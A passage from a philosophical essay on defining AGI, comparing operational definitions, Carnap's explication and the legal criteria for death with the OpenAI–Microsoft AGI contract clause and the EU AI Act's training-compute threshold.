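Bridgman accepted this and thought that, strictly, each procedure should have its own name, though for convenience scientists could use one name for two procedures that gave the same results wherever both could be used. The philosopher Carl Hempel replied that there would be no end to the concepts of length and temperature, and that scientists would lose the simple, unified laws they were looking for.

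The multiplication of concepts would be worse for AGI. A five-minute Turing test and a fifteen-minute one would define different concepts, and so would ARC-AGI-3 with each of its two harnesses. Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% would then measure different things, and OpenAI and ARC Prize would have had nothing to disagree about.

Bridgman could reply that we shouldn't assume two procedures measure the same thing until we have checked that their results agree. This reply is stronger for AGI than for length, because rulers and radar agree very closely, while GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA in a Turing test despite being far better at mathematics. He is right that two tests can share a name without measuring the same thing. But two tests may also disagree because one of them is bad, and we can call it bad only if we think both were meant to measure the same thing.

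### Repairing a test

A second objection is that if a procedure defines a concept, the procedure can't be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Donald Gillies with emphasising this point. If "weight" meant whatever a particular bathroom scale showed, the scale would be right even when it showed five kilograms with nobody on it. We call such a scale faulty because we mean something by "weight" that the scale is supposed to measure.

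If "AGI" meant a score of 85% on ARC-AGI-2, the four teams that reached that score in 2026 would each have built an AGI, and training a system on the puzzles would be a legitimate way to make it generally intelligent. ARC Prize accepts neither conclusion. It went on to write harder tests, which it could do only because its idea of general intelligence went beyond the tests it already had.

Bridgman later admitted that equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". Some psychologists who took up his ideas had used them more modestly. Edward Tolman, who studied how rats solve problems, measured hunger by the time since a rat was last fed, but he didn't deny that hunger was a feeling. So if a rat that hadn't eaten all day refused food because it was ill, he could still say that the time since its last meal was a poor measure of its hunger. Later psychologists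 treated such definitions as tools to be dropped if they stopped being useful.

A concept can also be useful without a test. Bridgman complained that parts of general relativity were too remote from anything a physicist could measure. Einstein answered that a theory can qualify as physics even if we can't test each of its statements separately. Likewise, a company could aim at general intelligence, and make sensible choices about what to build next, before it had any test for whether it had succeeded.

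### Carnap's explication

Carnap's reduction sentences fixed a term's meaning for some cases and left others open. He also described a more ambitious operation, explication, which replaces a vague concept with a more exact one that suits some purpose. His example was the word "fish". People once counted whales as fish because whales live in the sea and swim. Zoologists introduced a narrower concept that excludes whales. It didn't have to match what fishermen had meant, because it was better for studying animals.

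Carnap held that a replacement for a concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. Aguilera Briones applies these criteria to AGI. To be similar enough, a replacement has to keep breadth and the comparison with people. To be exact enough, it needs a stated test, a position on whether the system must be autonomous, and a specified group of people to compare it with. To be fruitful, its verdicts have to remain comparable over time.

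But whether a replacement is fruitful depends on its purpose. Aguilera Briones aims to settle public claims that AGI has arrived, and mentions three other purposes. People who only want a shared vocabulary can accept some vagueness. Forecasters want something that follows measurable trends. People who want to trigger safety measures early should accept false alarms that would be unacceptable in a public verdict. So there may be no single best replacement for "AGI", and we might want several.

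Explication avoids the problem Bridgman's view has with repairing a test, because it allows us to judge a replacement concept as bad. If the zoologists' concept of fish had included dolphins and excluded trout, other zoologists would have rejected it. But to judge whether a replacement is similar enough to the original concept, we have to consult the original, and people who disagree about AGI will disagree about which cases the replacement must still include.

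Explicating AGI is harder because money is at stake. A company might lose a great deal if an explication left out its best model, whereas fishermen lost nothing when zoologists decided that whales weren't fish. Aguilera Briones therefore requires, as Carnap didn't need to, that whoever redesigns the concept be independent of the result.

### Death: definition, criterion and tests

The law on death has had a working stand-in for more than forty years, although people still disagree about what death is.

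Before the 1950s, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain function all stopped at about the same time, so nobody had to decide which one marked death. With ventilators, a heart could keep beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. Doctors needed to know whether patients in this condition were alive, because a surgeon who removed a living patient's heart to save another risked breaking the laws against homicide.

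*On the definition and criterion of death* (Bernat, Culver and Gert, 1981) separated three things that people had been treating as one. The table lists them alongside the corresponding parts of the measure of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues.

| Level | Death | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The organism as a whole has permanently stopped functioning | An AI at least equals a well-educated adult in versatility and proficiency |
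| Criterion | The whole brain has irreversibly stopped functioning | It reaches that standard in ten broad abilities |
| Tests | Checks for responses, reflexes and unaided breathing | Particular tasks for each ability |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* describes a view that assigns the three levels to different experts: the definition mainly to philosophers, the criterion to lawyers and doctors together, and the tests to doctors alone.

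In the same year, a US presidential commission proposed a model law that became the American legal standard. Under this law, a person is dead once they have irreversibly lost either all circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain.

In *Defining Death in Theory and Practice*, Bernat, Culver and Gert objected that loss of brain function should be the only criterion of death. They argued that a criterion must be both necessary and sufficient for death, while a test is just a way of finding out whether someone has died. Loss of circulation and breathing isn't sufficient if it means that they no longer work unaided, since a man with an iron lung and a pacemaker might still be talking. It isn't necessary if it means that they have stopped even with the help of machines, because a ventilator can keep oxygen and blood moving in someone whose brain has permanently stopped working,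 and the commission agreed that such a person is dead.

The commission argued that most people recognise death from the loss of circulation without thinking about the brain. Bernat and colleagues replied that people would also recognise the death of someone flattened by a steamroller without thinking about the brain, but that being flattened isn't a criterion of death.

They were right about the logic, at least if we accept their definition. But legislators needed a rule doctors could use to decide which patients to pronounce dead, and it mattered little for that purpose whether heart and lung failure was a second criterion or a very good test.

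### Using the criterion while disputing the definition

Many philosophers think that we die when we permanently lose the capacity for consciousness. They disagree with Bernat and colleagues about a patient in a vegetative state, who breathes unaided and has cycles of sleep and waking but no awareness. If she will never regain consciousness, these philosophers would say that she has died, although she is not legally dead in any country.

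Both sides can still accept the hospital tests for brain death as sufficient, because a patient who meets them has almost certainly lost consciousness for good. The tests leave the vegetative patient's case undecided, and the law settles it by counting her as alive. A third group, who think that death requires the blood to stop moving, don't accept the tests even as sufficient.

The American legal standard for death by brain criteria requires the loss of all functions of the entire brain, but doctors don't test all of them. Many patients who meet the tests don't strictly meet the legal standard, because the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, still regulates the release of a hormone that controls the body's water balance.

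Some doctors and philosophers say that releasing a hormone is an "activity" and not a "function". Others take "all functions" to mean all the critical ones. British doctors use a criterion centred on the brainstem, under which the hypothalamus doesn't matter. Critics of brain death say that the hormone shows these patients are alive. Everyone accepts the test results, so the results can't settle the disagreement. To decide whether the hormone matters, and so how to repair the tests, the parties have to go back to their concept of death.

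The arrangement has drawbacks for people who reject the criterion. Doctors in California declared a girl called Jahi McMath dead in 2013 because her brain had stopped functioning. Her heart went on beating, and she was declared dead a second time in New Jersey in 2018, after her circulation and breathing had stopped. New Jersey lets people refuse in advance to be declared dead on the basis of brain function, and some bioethicists want other places to do the same.

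Some philosophers would go further and draw different lines between life and death for different purposes, such as organ donation and life insurance. Critics answer that people don't want to be told that a relative is partly dead. Burial, inheritance and the end of a marriage also all depend on a death, and it would be confusing if a woman were dead for some of these purposes and alive for others. Much less depends on whether a machine is an AGI, so it would do little harm for a contract, a regulator and a forecasting website to use three different thresholds.

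### A body consumed by fire

*This is very confusingly presented*, a forum post about a reported definition of AGI, gives the example of someone announcing that we finally know what death is, because a person is dead when fire has completely consumed the body. Everyone in the dispute about death would accept this as true, but we would learn nothing from it about what death is.

Everyone accepts fire or a steamroller as sufficient for death because either one destroys whatever anyone thinks life depends on, including the brain, the heart, consciousness and the organism as a whole. For the same reason, neither can help us choose between these views. An AGI test that everyone accepted because it was so extreme, such as outperforming every person at every task, wouldn't help us choose between rival definitions of AGI either.

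OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as systems that could make about $100 billion in profit. The post treated this as a sufficient condition for AGI, as fire is for death, and complained that it didn't explain AGI. The complaint is fair, but the post shouldn't have granted that the condition is sufficient. Nobody has shown that profit guarantees general intelligence in the way that fire guarantees death.

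### The OpenAI and Microsoft clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing. Under the companies' agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). OpenAI's charter already defined AGI in terms of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, but Willison notes that a contract involving so much money needs something more concrete.

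In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported on an agreement the companies had made the year before. Under the agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI "only when" its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total its earliest investors were entitled to.

"Only when" makes the profit figure a necessary condition for AGI, not a sufficient one, though many readers concluded that AGI had been redefined as profit. The Decoder's account of the same report fits this reading. It describes the profit figure as an addition to a definition much like the charter's, so that OpenAI's systems had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and also be able to produce the money. The forum post therefore mistook a necessary condition for a sufficient one, as did Willison when he paraphrased the condition as AGI arriving "whenever" the systems could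 generate the profit.

According to a report excerpted by OODAloop, OpenAI's executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. Each company's view matched its interests, since a declaration would have helped OpenAI and hurt Microsoft.

Under a new agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft signed in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) listed what depended on the panel's verdict, but didn't say who would be on the panel or what definition it would use. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process for applying it were unchanged. Two months later they replaced most of the conditions that mentioned AGI with dates (OpenAI, 2026).

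| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's share of revenue paid to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |

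The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison took to mean that the AGI clause was dead. The immediate cause of the change seems to have been commercial and unrelated to intelligence. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon, and that Microsoft thought this might violate their contract.

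When reporters asked in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that he spoke 129 days after the new terms, and that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. It accuses OpenAI of replacing a testable claim with a mood.

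The omission is worth asking about because GDPval is the closest thing OpenAI has to a test of its charter's definition. The timing is harder to interpret. Under the old terms, a declaration that the panel upheld would have ended OpenAI's payments, so OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early. After April it no longer had that reason, which ought to make its opinion slightly more credible. But it also risked less by being wrong, because no panel would check its claim.

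### Whether profit shows general intelligence

Neither making a profit nor turning $100,000 into $1 million is necessary for general intelligence. A generally intelligent machine might earn no profit because its makers gave it away, or because several companies built equally good machines and competition drove the price down to the cost of running them.

Making $100 billion in profit isn't sufficient for AGI either. Apple has made far more than that by selling phones and computers, which aren't AGIs. An AI company could reach that figure with a very popular product that was good at only one thing. Large profits would be some evidence that a company's systems could do a wide range of valuable work, but profits also depend on its prices, costs and rivals.

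The figure made more sense as a term in a contract. Microsoft was putting money into a company that could end Microsoft's rights by announcing a scientific breakthrough. It needed to know that this wouldn't happen before it could earn its return, and the threshold was the total return due to the early investors. For that purpose, the $100 billion didn't need to have any connection with intelligence.

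In *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence*, Thurrott asks why the companies didn't tie the deal to profits and leave AGI out of it. The implied criticism seems right. A clause about "the payout threshold" would have protected Microsoft just as well, and nobody would have mistaken it for a theory of intelligence.

The reported wording also lost some of the advantage of using money, which is that accountants can add up the profits a company has made. It referred to the profits the company's systems have "the ability to generate", which have to be forecast, and OpenAI and Microsoft would have had good reason to forecast them differently.

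The panel had a different weakness. Its members might have been independent and still have disagreed for the same reasons as everyone else. If the companies had kept the clause and asked a panel whether Astra was an AGI, the answer would presumably have been yes if the members agreed with Forrester and no if they agreed with Marcus. Doctors who pronounce patients dead have less of this problem because the law gives them a criterion to apply. The dates that replaced the panel are better still in this respect, since anyone can tell when 2030 is over.

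### Computing thresholds in EU law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses a number more cautiously. Under the Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" have extra duties, such as testing the models for dangerous behaviour and reporting serious incidents. A model is classed as posing this risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

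That definition would be hard to apply to every new model, so Article 51 adds a threshold. If developers used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. The developers have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will reach it.

A developer can rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, doesn't pose systemic risks despite the computing that went into it, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the group, after considering things such as its test results and how many people use it. So crossing the threshold is neither necessary nor sufficient for the extra duties, but it determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the argument. The number replaces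 the concept in ordinary cases, but people still use the concept to settle disputed ones.

Training computation is a convenient measure because developers know it, at least roughly, before they release a model and often before they finish training it. OpenAI and Microsoft also used it in their 2025 agreement. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, the models would be subject to computing limits well above what the leading models of the time had needed.

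The connection between computing and capability changes over time, though. As training methods improve, a model can become dangerous with fewer operations and so fall below a fixed threshold. The most advanced models also keep getting better, so a model just above the threshold may be far behind them and no longer belong in the group the threshold is meant to identify. The Act allows for both changes by letting the Commission adjust the threshold.

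### When a stand-in works

A stand-in needs a fixed purpose, because its mistakes can be harmless for one purpose and serious for another. Suppose p is the probability that the concept applies, given the test result. Let a be the cost of acting as if it applies when it doesn't, and b the cost of failing to act when it does. Acting is the better choice when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × a, which is the same as

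p > a ÷ (a + b)

If a regulator thinks overlooking a dangerous model is nine times as bad as burdening a harmless one, it should act whenever p is above 1/10. If we think declaring a living patient dead is 9,999 times as bad as treating a dead one as alive for a little longer, a doctor should wait until p is above 0.9999 before declaring death. A result that left us 50% sure would therefore be more than enough for the regulator but far from enough for the doctor, so a pass mark chosen for one purpose shouldn't be used for another.

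A threshold test's errors have to be tolerable in both directions. A few writers on death would wait until the body begins to decay, so that no living person is declared dead. But waiting that long would make most organ transplants impossible and expose other patients to infection. Doctors accept a small risk of declaring a living person dead because the only way to eliminate it would be to treat far too many dead people as alive.

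In a contract, the two costs fall on different parties. If the panel had wrongly verified AGI, Microsoft would have lost money, and if it had wrongly refused, OpenAI would have. No pass mark was best for both companies, so they had to bargain over where to set it.

This is also why the judge should be independent. Aguilera Briones would ask who certifies the result and whether anyone can appeal, as well as who can change a rule and who gains from it. A judge with a stake in the result may still be right, but if the test leaves room for judgement, the losing side will have a good reason not to accept the verdict. Independence matters less when the test is very simple, which is another advantage of dates.

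Finally, someone must be able to revise the threshold test when it no longer matches the concept. The American law on death requires doctors to follow "accepted medical standards", so they can improve the tests without a new law. OpenAI and Microsoft, by contrast, had to renegotiate their contract to change their clause. Revisions should apply only to later cases, since a developer who met the old threshold, or planned to stay under it, relied on the old rule.

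People can apply a threshold test without thinking about the concept it stands in for, but they need the concept to revise the test. A police officer can use a breath tester without a view on what drunkenness is. The legislators who set the limit need such a view to judge whether the limit is too high.
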